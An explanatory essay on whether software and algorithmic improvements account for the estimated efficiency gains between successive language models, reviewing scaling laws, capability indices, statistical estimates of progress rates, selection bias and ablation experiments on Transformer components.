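# Can software improvements alone explain the performance gap between successive AI models?

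## The argument and the units in which it is made

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and, after further training, can answer questions, write programs and carry out tasks on a computer. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek release new models every few months. A new model usually scores higher than its predecessor on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and tasks for comparing models. Some of the improvement comes from using more computation in training. Researchers usually attribute the rest to "algorithmic progress" or "software progress", meaning better ways of turning computation into capability, and they estimate that this progress is very fast. Yet the changes visible in published model designs look modest. Several researchers have therefore asked whether many small improvements can add up to the estimated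 total, and what explains the difference if they cannot.

### What changes from one model to the next

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Architecture is the design of the network. Nearly all current language models are variants of the Transformer, a 2017 design that displaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM). The training recipe is the set of choices about how to run the training, such as which optimizer to use, how large its adjustments should be at each point, and how to divide a compute budget between more parameters and more text. Parameters are the network's internal numbers, and the optimizer is the procedure that adjusts them. The training data has moved from loosely filtered web pages towards heavily filtered, commissioned and machine-generated material.

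Training also has stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest, the model learns to predict text. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to success. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that the shift towards using reinforcement learning to teach models to write out a chain of thought before answering came in 2024. These "reasoning models" also use more compute when they answer, which counts of training compute do not include.

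Whether software explains the progress depends on how broadly "software" is defined. In the narrow sense, software gains are improvements from changes to architecture, optimizer and training recipe, at fixed data and compute. In the broad sense, they are all improvements that don't come from more training compute, including those from better data, post-training and longer answers, even though longer answers take extra compute to generate.

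Software can explain most of the progress or little of it, depending on which of the two senses is used. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points to Alibaba's Qwen3, whose architecture and training setup he calls practically identical to those of Meta's much weaker Llama 2. He credits the difference almost entirely to bigger and better-targeted datasets. If he is right, the software gain between those two models is close to nothing in the narrow sense and enormous in the broad sense, which includes data. Millidge argues from experience in the field and offers no measurements. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment on small models and estimated the efficiency gain from 2019 to 2025 at 3.7-fold for model recipes and 12.0-fold for data.

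### Loss, scaling laws and compute-equivalent gains

The oldest yardstick for a language model is its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment; the loss is the average of −log(probability) over the words that actually came next. Lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's loss or score to training compute, model size or data. For loss and compute the usual form is

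loss = E + A × (compute)^(−α)

where E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, A is a constant, and α sets how quickly the rest shrinks. The exponent is small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted 0.093 in their Transformer experiments. With α at a round 0.1, ten times the compute removes only about 21% of the reducible loss.

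The same curve also means that a small reduction in loss can be equivalent to a large increase in compute. Researchers use the term compute-equivalent gain for the factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute needed to reach a given performance. A new optimizer that cut the reducible loss by 5% at unchanged compute would have a compute-equivalent gain of 1.67. Very large software gains are surprising partly because they are reported in this unit. On a single curve with an exponent of 0.1, a 22,000-fold gain corresponds to a 63% cut in reducible loss, which is still large but sounds less extraordinary.

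Gundlach and his co-authors, most of them at MIT, define the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach a given performance, the new method needs C/f(C). The gain is scale-invariant if f is the same at every level of compute, and scale-dependent if f changes with compute, usually by rising as compute increases. When a gain is scale-dependent, a statement such as "this change is worth 3x" is incomplete unless it specifies the amount of compute at which it holds.

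Amodei explains his "compute multipliers" in dollars rather than FLOP: with a 2x multiplier, a developer gets for $5 million the coding performance that used to cost $10 million. His definition includes running a model more efficiently on the hardware. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that this leads to double counting. He imagines a developer whose chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, speed falls to 40%, and engineering work brings it back to 60%. The engineers could fairly claim a 1.5x multiplier, but anyone who has already counted the larger cluster as "more compute" would be counting part of the same progress twice.

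Some changes have no sensible compute equivalent. Byrnes lists the ability to handle images, the use of outside tools, and training on human feedback. No amount of extra training would have let a text-only model process a photograph, so there is no figure for how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one.

### Measuring the performance gap

Loss works poorly for comparing models trained on different data, because a model best predicts the kind of text it was trained on. Patel and Han therefore scored their models on benchmarks. However, a single benchmark stops distinguishing the best models within a year or two, because they all get nearly everything right.

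The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is an attempt to get round this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, devised the method, and the research institute Epoch AI maintains the index. The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then fits all of them together so that

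expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the fit uses benchmark scores and nothing else, with no assumption about a model's compute or release date. The scale is arbitrary: Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences carry meaning. In its list of scores Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, at 137.6, with a 90% interval from 134.9 to 139.4, so GPT-5, released that August, leads it by about 12 points. The index has the weaknesses of its ingredients. Developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and one number hides specialization. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, built mostly on internal benchmarks; a secondhand summary titled *Epoch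 AI* warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

A difference of this kind is the performance gap: the measured difference in capability between two models. To turn it into a statement about software, someone has to convert points into compute. Ho and colleagues do so with a straight line,

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

in which k is the capability that each multiplication of compute buys and b is the quality of the software. A better recipe or better data raises b. They keep k the same for all models, which amounts to assuming that software gains are scale-invariant, and they say that they lacked the data to test this.

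### Splitting a gain into compute and software

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the software. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(effective compute) = log(training compute) + log(software gain)

In a hypothetical case, Model B leads Model A by 15 points on a capability index. Among models with identical software, each tenfold increase in training compute has added 10 points, so the lead is equivalent to one and a half tenfold increases, or roughly 30 times the effective compute. According to the developer's records, B used 5 times the training compute of A, which leaves a 6-fold gain from software. In base-10 logarithms, the total gain of 1.48 is the sum of 0.70 from compute and 0.78 from software, so software accounts for a little over half of it.

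Now suppose that B's technical report describes three changes, and that careful tests find gains of 1.5x, 1.3x and 1.2x from them. Multiplied together, these give 2.34x. The unexplained remainder is the part of an estimated total software gain that the identified changes do not account for. Here the total was 6x, so the remainder is a factor of about 2.6 (6 divided by 2.34).

The performance gap and the remainder are easy to confuse, but the remainder can be large even when the gap is zero. If the same developer had built a Model C that only matched A, but with a tenth of the compute, the performance gap would be zero and the software gain would be 10-fold, perhaps including a large remainder. More training compute can explain a performance gap, but it cannot explain a remainder unless someone miscounted the compute, because the calculation has already accounted for compute.

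### The argument

Stated as premises, the case against "many small changes" runs as follows.

1. The total software gain over the period is large.
2. Each known change to architecture or training recipe is worth a small factor.
3. The known changes, taken together, fall well short of the total.
4. Therefore something other than the known changes supplies the remainder.

In Epoch AI's newsletter, one writer's best guess is that software cuts the compute needed for a given capability about 10-fold each year. At that rate, the almost six years between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 imply a million-fold efficiency gain. Unlike GPT-2, DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each word. It also has newer ways of relating words to one another and tracking their positions. The writer finds it hard to see how these changes could produce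 a million-fold gain.

The example is weaker than it looks, partly because his 80% interval for the annual rate runs from 2-fold to 50-fold. Over six years, those rates compound to 64-fold and about 16 billion-fold, and a 64-fold gain would hardly need explaining. The example also compares a total that includes gains from data and post-training with a narrow list of design changes, so the list is bound to fall short. The writer himself thinks better data explains much of the shortfall.

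Gundlach and colleagues use a better-documented total, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that an earlier statistical study inferred from past models. The innovations they tested in small experiments yielded a combined gain of less than 10-fold.

People who dispute the argument attack different premises. Byrnes accepts that the changes are small. He guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm have added less than 10-fold since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, and he concludes that the large totals are mostly artefacts. He also says that he has no experience of training language models. Amodei, who has a great deal of that experience, doubts that the changes are small. He writes that every leading company regularly finds multipliers, often around 1.2x, sometimes around 2x and occasionally around 10x.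 He guessed that the combined rate in early 2025 was about 4x a year, but he does not say what the changes were, so outsiders cannot check that figure.

### How many small changes would it take?

If every change multiplies the gain by the same factor g, a total gain G needs log(G)/log(g) of them. Rounded up, the numbers are:

| Size of each change | Changes needed for 22,000-fold | Changes needed for 1,000,000-fold |
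|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 55 | 76 |
| 1.5x | 25 | 35 |
| 2x | 15 | 20 |
| 10x | 5 | 6 |

Twenty-five changes over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 is a little more than two a year, and fifty-five is five a year. Neither rate is absurd for a research field of this size. So the arithmetic alone does not refute the idea that many small changes produced the 22,000-fold gain, since small improvements multiply quickly.

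The count is demanding because the changes must be independent, with each keeping its full gain when combined with all the others. Real improvements often fix overlapping problems, and a new optimizer replaces the old one, whereas in the table their gains are multiplied together. Gundlach and colleagues found that changes in combination gave less than the product of their separate gains. If overlap removed a third of the gain on the logarithmic scale, 37 changes of 1.5x would be needed instead of 25.

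The list of publicly known changes is also short. Patel and Han name eight or nine kinds of change between the GPT-2 recipe and that of OLMo-2, a recent open model. If the overall 3.7x gain is spread evenly among them, each contributes less than 1.2x. On those numbers, the top row of the table is the relevant one, and nobody has published a list of fifty-five changes.

### A remainder is a subtraction

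Researchers infer the remainder by estimating a total and removing their estimates of the known parts, so every error in the total passes straight into it. In the invented case, the remainder depends heavily on how many points a tenfold increase in compute is assumed to be worth, even though the models, their scores and their training runs stay the same. If it was really worth 7.5 points, the 15-point lead equals a 100-fold gain in effective compute, software accounts for 20-fold, and the remainder rises from 2.6 to 8.5. If it was worth 12.5 points, the total falls to about 16-fold, software to 3.2-fold, and the remainder to less than 1.4, which a single overlooked change could explain.

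Real calculations vary just as widely. When Gundlach and colleagues add published estimates for other innovations to their small-scale measurements, they account for about 76-fold of the 22,000-fold total, which leaves a factor of 290. When they extrapolate the scale-dependent gains up to the compute budgets of 2023, they account for 3,360-fold, and the remaining factor falls to 6.5. Both sides of the subtraction must also be in the same units. If the total is measured on benchmarks and the individual changes are measured in loss, it is hard to say what the difference represents.

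And a remainder carries no label. A factor of 6.5 might be one undiscovered cause, a dozen minor ones, or a mistake. The candidates are:

- More training compute: the newer model, or a larger model that generated its training data, may have used more compute than the count includes.
- Gains that grow with scale: a change that looks minor in a cheap test may be worth much more in a full-sized training run.
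- Better data: developers may have found, filtered, bought or generated material that teaches more per operation.
- Reinforcement learning: training on tasks with checkable answers, together with the longer reasoning that it encourages, may raise scores in ways that studies of pretraining miss.
- Unpublished methods: companies may use improvements to architecture or recipe that they have never disclosed.
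- Errors of measurement: the estimated total may be too high, because of wrong compute figures, doubtful statistical assumptions or models tuned to the benchmarks.

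## Statistical estimates from past models

The large totals in the argument's first premise come from statistics on existing models. A researcher collects the performance score, training compute and release date of each model, then fits an equation that contains both compute and date. If a 2022 model beats a 2018 model that had the same training compute, something else must have improved in those four years, and the researcher attributes the effect of the date to software. Because the date is only a stand-in for software, its estimated effect also includes anything else that improved over time and is missing from the dataset, such as better training text, and any error in the compute figures that grew or shrank over the years.

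### Software progress as a date effect

Later work usually starts from the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one from the Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models had all the data the analysis needed, which were a loss, a publication date, a parameter count and the amount of training text. The main analysis uses at most three models per paper, so that near-duplicates don't make the result look more certain than it is.

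They began with a scaling law that splits the reducible loss into two parts, one for the model being too small and one for it having read too little:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of word fragments in the training text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. They then let the calendar inflate both quantities:

effective N = N × exp(α′ × years)
effective D = D × exp(β′ × years)

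A model from a later year therefore behaves as if it were larger and trained on more text than it really was. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the growth rates of effective N and effective D add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The team tried about 90 versions of the equation, testing each on models left out of the fit. Their preferred version's predictions account for about 91% of the variation in the held-out data.

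On that version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a yearly gain of 2.7x, with an interval from 1.8x to 6.3x. Pooling the ten best versions gives a similar median, 7.8 months, but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The 22,000-fold total is an extrapolation of this trend. Gundlach and colleagues date it from 2012 to 2023, while Ho and colleagues start in 2014, the year of the earliest model whose training compute they know. They call the extrapolation naive, and they never observed a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, between any two models in their data. Compounding makes the total very sensitive to its inputs. A halving time of 8.4 months gives about 7,400-fold over nine years and 20,000-fold over ten. The two ends of the 95% interval for the halving time give nine-year totals of about 190-fold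 and about 17 million-fold.

Two identifiable changes account for part of the 22,000-fold gain. The team gave Transformers their own term in the equation and estimated their compute-equivalent gain at 7.2x for a budget of 10^25 FLOP, with an interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. They also calculated that the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data gives a gain of 2x to 4x at the scale of the largest models. Multiplied together, the two gains come to between 14x and 29x, which leaves a factor of roughly 760 to 1,500 for all other changes in those years.

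Software looks much less important when the same researchers estimate what improved models' performance rather than what saved compute. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the period, which is 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. To compare particular pairs of models, they used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, larger models and more data account for 81% of the predicted improvement and software for 19%. Between an early 2018 Transformer and GPT-3, the split is 93% to 7%. Across all the pairs, scale accounts for 60–95% and software for 5–40%.

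The falling share doesn't necessarily mean that researchers ran out of good ideas after the Transformer. The notes in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* report that the first author has said the decline isn't robust. The share also fell partly because companies were quickly increasing their compute budgets, and a small share of a huge improvement can still be equivalent to a lot of compute.

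The 22,000-fold figure does not fit either definition of software neatly. It is narrower than the broad definition because it excludes post-training. But it includes improvements in training text, because better text and algorithms that use text more efficiently both reduce the amount a developer needs, and the equation cannot separate the two effects.

### Benchmark scores and the slope k

Ho and colleagues returned to the question in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, this time using capability scores from 38 benchmarks instead of loss. They modeled capability as k × log(training compute) + b, where b is the software term. Fitting one line to all models would overestimate k, because later models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, and the slope would include the gains from both. So they estimated k within families of models that share a recipe and a dataset and differ mainly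 in size. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta, with four models in each. They then calculated b for every other model by subtracting k × log(training compute) from its capability score, and took the yearly rise in b among the leading models as their measure of software progress.

For the original LLaMA family, k is 0.18, and with that slope b rises by 0.30 a year. The logarithm is the natural one, so each multiplication of compute by e (about 2.72) buys 0.18 points. Software delivered 0.30 points, equal to 1.67 such multiplications, and exp(0.30/0.18) = exp(1.67), or about 5x a year. The other families give different answers:

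| Where k comes from | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly software gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x (7–50) |
| All models together | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7x (1.1–6.5) |

A lower slope k raises the estimate of software progress in two ways. The growth in compute explains less of the rise in capability, so b accounts for more of it, and each point of b is equivalent to more compute. Together, these effects raise the estimate from 4x a year to 20x when k falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

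Ho and colleagues average k across the three families to get 0.168, which gives a central estimate of 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x. They are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. Their ordinary regression of capability on compute and date gave about 20x. The estimate in the bottom row of the table, from the same project, is 2.7x. Most of that spread comes from how they separated compute from time, and the data provide little basis for choosing one method over another.

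The slope, k, matters just as much when comparing a single pair of models. On this scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The gap of 0.56 points is equivalent to 16 times the effective compute if k is 0.20, and to 106 times if k is 0.12.

### Compute at the frontier, recipes below it

A date effect treats all developers in a given year as equally good. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped that assumption. They wanted to know whether the leading companies have proprietary methods that give them more performance for the same compute. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, all scored on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The equation is

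log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The log-odds are the logarithm of score / (1 − score), which keeps the relationship roughly linear near the top and bottom of the test. The period effect represents progress shared by all developers, the developer effect represents a company's lasting advantage, and the residual represents whatever is specific to one model. Each can be converted to a compute factor by dividing it by 0.79 and raising ten to the result. The effect for the latest period is 0.69, so shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5, which is about 3.5x a year.

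In the regression, all the shared gain came in the first half of the window, since the effect for the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, was already 0.70. The standard errors are wide enough to allow for some later progress, but the estimates show no sign of the steady exponential progress that the 2024 study assumed.

Compute is the largest factor in performance at the frontier, the highest score reached at a given time. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Corrected for guessing, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 points in log-odds. A roughly 5,000-fold increase in compute contributed 2.9 points, more than the entire rise. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3, while the model-specific residual subtracted 1.3. Their headline figure, that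 compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance, refers to the level of the top scores, where compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

These shares are uncertain. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the researchers relied on an outside website's estimate. If the true number were a tenth of that, and the fitted slope stayed the same, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 points, which is still most of the rise. Compute also remained the main driver when the researchers repeated the analysis without any of the website's estimates. The slope is a larger source of uncertainty. Among large models from major developers it is only 0.47, and at that rate the same growth in compute would account for 1.7 of the 2.5 points, or a little over two-thirds. The researchers also left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute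 those models use while answering. With those models included, frontier progress depends somewhat less on scale.

Below the frontier, the developer's methods matter far more. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, fell 50-fold over the study period. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. The researchers estimate that Microsoft gets 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. Microsoft's lead may be due in large part to its training data, since its Phi models are a standard example of training on synthetic text.

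OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI matter most to the hypothesis that the remainder consists of unpublished methods. Their estimated advantages are positive, about 10-fold in OpenAI's case, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero in the full sample. The study provides good evidence that proprietary methods exist, mostly from companies that make small, efficient models. It provides much less evidence about the laboratories with the strongest models.

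The 80–90% share attributed to compute may not apply to the difference between a model and its successor. Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 came from different companies, and GPT-4.5 had thousands of times the compute. Across the whole sample, models near the top of the compute range used 1,321 times as much as models near the bottom, and a factor that varies this much will explain much of the variation in scores. A successor often has only a few times the compute of its predecessor, and at the fitted slope, tripling compute adds 0.38 points of log-odds. Within a single developer, after allowing for compute and date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, equivalent to about 1.3 points. These remaining differences in efficiency can easily outweigh the effect of compute when comparing two successive models. The developer effect doesn't explain the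 gap either, because a constant company advantage applies to both models and cancels out.

### Why estimates run from 3x to 60x a year

The figure of 60x comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For a given capability level, the post takes the first model to reach it and the later models that reached it with successively less training compute. The slope of a line through those models is the rate at which the compute needed to reach that level falls. The post repeats this at a series of levels for models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and another composite benchmark score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A weighted average of the slopes gives about 60x a year, and their median is 16x. The post's forecast for the following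 year was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, pretraining only, 2012–2023 | 2.7x |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, early 2023 to late 2024 | about 3.5x |
| Ho and colleagues, *Rosetta Stone* | Benchmark capability, leading models | 6x |
| MIRI, median | Cost of catching up to an earlier model | 16x |
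| MIRI, weighted average | Cost of catching up to an earlier model | about 60x |

Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. MIRI's estimate is for developers catching up to an existing model. Unlike the developer of the world's best model, a follower knows that the goal is reachable, may have read how the leader got there, and can train on text that the leader's model wrote. So a catch-up rate of 16x or 60x does not imply that the next frontier model will be that much more efficient than the last. This is consistent with Mertens and colleagues' finding that the largest efficiency gains were well below the frontier. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, criticized MIRI's method but agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up.

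The estimated rate depends heavily on the capability level chosen. Ho and colleagues tried the same kind of direct matching as a check on their main result. The compute required fell 400-fold a year in the band from 1.2 to 1.5 on their capability scale, 10-fold in the partly overlapping band from 1.4 to 1.7, and 2-fold near the top of the scale. Each estimate rests on a handful of models, so one unusual model can determine the rate. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Treated as a monthly trend, that would be an improvement of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year. The gap arose because xAI had used a great deal of compute, not because software was improving that quickly.

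Tracking only the model that used the least compute to reach each performance level introduces another bias. Compute estimates are noisy, and a model is more likely to appear to set a new record if its compute has been underestimated than if it has been overestimated. The errors therefore push the measured rate up rather than averaging out.

Outsiders also can't count all the compute that goes into a model, because many developers keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) notes that there is too little public data on post-training compute to establish a trend. When a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, the larger model's compute usually goes uncounted as well. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability for about 3% of the training compute. That looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold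 only if one ignores the compute spent on the larger model. Ho and colleagues excluded the models they knew to be trained this way from their main analysis. Including them changed the central estimate only from 6x to 5x, which is mildly reassuring, although companies often don't disclose which models were trained on others' outputs.

Underestimating compute distorts estimates of software progress most over short periods. If the newer model's compute is understated by half, the estimated software gain is twice its true size. That error raises the estimated yearly rate by only 8% when spread over nine years, but doubles it for two models released a year apart.

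### Developers choose their compute

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, has a more basic objection. Developers don't receive their compute budgets and datasets at random. They decide how much to spend after seeing how well their methods work, perhaps in small trials. Whitfill shows what follows in a simplified version of the 2024 equation that keeps only the data term:

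ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(data) − γ × years − β × ε

Here ε is how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind the average for the year, and the rate of software progress is γ/β. (γ is a simpler label for his yearly coefficient.) Researchers can't observe ε, so they fit the equation without it. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the effect of better methods to data, which makes the estimate of β too high and the estimated rate of software progress too low. If developers with better methods use less data, the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate is too high.

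Better methods could plausibly go with either larger or smaller datasets. Companies that are good at collecting data tend to be good at training models too, but a company well ahead on methods can win with a modest dataset and has less reason to pay for a larger one. Whitfill ran simulations with the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate fell to 16.5% when the correlation between methods and data was 0.5, and rose to 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against relying on the exact sizes of these effects because they depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

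One hint that the 2024 study overestimates progress comes from controlled experiments that hold the algorithm fixed. They put β at about 0.37, whereas the study's value is about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, the study's rate might be nine times too high. Correcting the whole estimate by this factor would cut it from 2.7x a year to 1.12x, and the nine-year total from 7,400-fold to 2.7-fold.

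That is probably too drastic. Whitfill calls it a first pass, because the experiments and the historical data differ in many other ways, and the 2024 paper attributes the discrepancy to the scale of its models. A total of 2.7-fold is also hard to reconcile with older direct comparisons. A study by Hernandez and Brown, cited in the 2024 paper, found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. Still, Anson Ho, who is first author of the 2024 paper and wrote the Epoch AI review, describes Whitfill's point as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own work.

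Even if all developers were alike, the effects of compute and software would be hard to separate, because both have grown throughout the period on record and one may contribute to the other's growth. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model investment in compute as a source of better algorithms. This is plausible because researchers need compute to test ideas. If so, part of the date effect attributed to software is a delayed return on compute, and a statistical split between the two does not show what would have happened if compute had stayed constant.

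### What this does to the first premise

In the Epoch AI review, the error bars on published estimates of software progress together range from 1.1x to 300x a year. Ho still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, because different methods and individual cases support this. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on the MMLU benchmark with the same training compute, and a comparison with other GPT models implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year. The agreement between methods is some evidence for Ho's view, but weaker evidence than if the datasets were independent. Several of the studies use Epoch AI's compute figures, and most share the problem that Whitfill describes.

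Software has probably made models much more efficient, but how much of that gain remains unexplained is far less certain. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain. If the nine-year total lies at the top of its 95% interval, a factor of 5,000 remains unexplained. If it lies at the bottom, at 190-fold, the gain from known changes would exceed the total.

Suppose two models are released a year apart, and the newer one's known changes are worth 2x. If software improves 2.7x a year, that leaves an unexplained factor of 1.35, which one overlooked tweak could account for. At 60x a year, the unexplained factor would be 30, too large for any plausible collection of overlooked tweaks. But 60x is a catch-up rate, so most of that factor would come from wrongly applying it to a new frontier model.

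## Experiments that remove one change at a time

An ablation avoids most of these statistical problems. A researcher takes a modern model, swaps one component for its older version, trains both models under the same conditions and compares how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Because only that component differs, the extra compute the altered model needs shows how much the newer version saves. Gundlach and colleagues ran a series of ablations to find out which changes had produced the 22,000-fold gain.

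### Five components of a small Transformer

Their test model had 3.6 million parameters, about one thirty-fifth as many as the smallest GPT-2. They measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next word fragment a probability of about 1 in 200. They also tried at least three learning rates for each version. The learning rate sets how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. A rate that suited only the new component could make the old one look worse than it is.

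They tested five kinds of component:

- Activation functions are simple curves through which each layer passes its numbers. Without them, a stack of layers would collapse into a single linear calculation. The older GeLU bends each number separately, while SwiGLU computes a second set of numbers and uses them as gates on the first.
- Positional encodings carry word order, which attention, the operation that relates words to one another, otherwise ignores. The 2017 Transformer added a fixed pattern of sine waves to each word's numbers. Rotary encoding rotates the numbers by an angle that depends on position, so that the match between two words depends on the distance between them.
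- Normalization rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them in a steady range. LayerNorm subtracts their mean and divides by their spread, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction. Early Transformers normalized after each block of the network, and newer ones do it before.
- Learning-rate schedules raise the learning rate at the start of training and then lower it. They differ mainly in the shape of the decline.
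- Optimizers turn the error signal into parameter changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all parameters, whereas AdamW adapts the step for each one.

| Component | Older version | Newer version | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| Positional encoding | Sine waves | Rotary | 1.44x |
| Placement of normalization | After each block | Before each block | 1.87x |
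| Type of normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09x |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root or linear | Cosine | under 1.05x |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67x |

Every gain in the table is below 2x. The gains are about the size of Amodei's small and medium multipliers, 1.2x and 2x, but none is close to his occasional 10x.

### Gains in combination

Gundlach and colleagues then built a "Retro" Transformer that combined the old activation function, positional encoding, normalization and schedule. The gains measured separately for these changes multiply to 3.55x, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33x as efficient as the Retro one. When the comparison starts from an LSTM, the separate gains multiply to 21.7x, but the measured gain is 7.9x.

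They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the modern car was not built for it. Similarly, reverting one part of a well-matched design does extra damage, and the test attributes all of it to that part.

The overlap between the gains is less certain than these figures suggest. The researchers calculated the combined gains from curves fitted across models of several sizes, but they had no such curves for most of the single changes. They also compared individual training runs, in which the modern Transformer beats the Retro one by 2.7x. On that comparison, the separate gains overstate the combined gain by a factor of 1.3, compared with 2.7 on the fitted curves.

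A second experiment found almost no overlap. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added changes to a plain GPT-2-style model rather than removing them. They did this at two model sizes and trained each version for 50,000 steps. They calculated the gain by dividing the number of steps the plain model took to reach its final loss by the number the changed model took to reach the same loss.

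| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| All three together | 3.48x | 1.80x |

The separate gains multiply to 3.65x at the smaller size and 1.92x at the larger, close to the measured totals. This fits the car analogy, since adding a part to a plain design does not separate parts that work well together. But only two of the three changes could have affected the number of steps. FlashAttention performs the same attention calculation with less traffic between a chip's memories, so it should not change the number of steps, and the 6% gain at the smaller size is presumably noise.

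Sanderson and colleagues report gains below 1 for two other changes to attention. This contradicts their definition of a gain, because both changes ended with a lower loss than the plain model at the larger size. The second decimal places of their gains therefore mean little, but the rough sizes, between 1.3x and 1.9x for the changes that helped, agree with the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues.

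### The remainder of 290

Gundlach and colleagues could not test everything, so they took three gains from published work: about 2x for mixture of experts, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for tokenizers, the programs that cut text into fragments. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9x gives the 75.8x used to calculate the remainder of 290.

Each of the borrowed figures is open to dispute, but none of the corrections below comes close to closing the gap on its own. For mixture of experts, Sanderson and colleagues prefer 7x, based on comparing models with equal compute per word. That would cut the remainder to about 83. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks the tokenizer figure is too high because it comes from the poor choice of an English-based tokenizer for multilingual text. Without any tokenizer gain, the remainder would be about 460. The 7.9x also leaves out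 the choice of optimizer, since the LSTM was trained with AdamW too. Multiplying in the full 1.67x would reduce the remainder to about 170.

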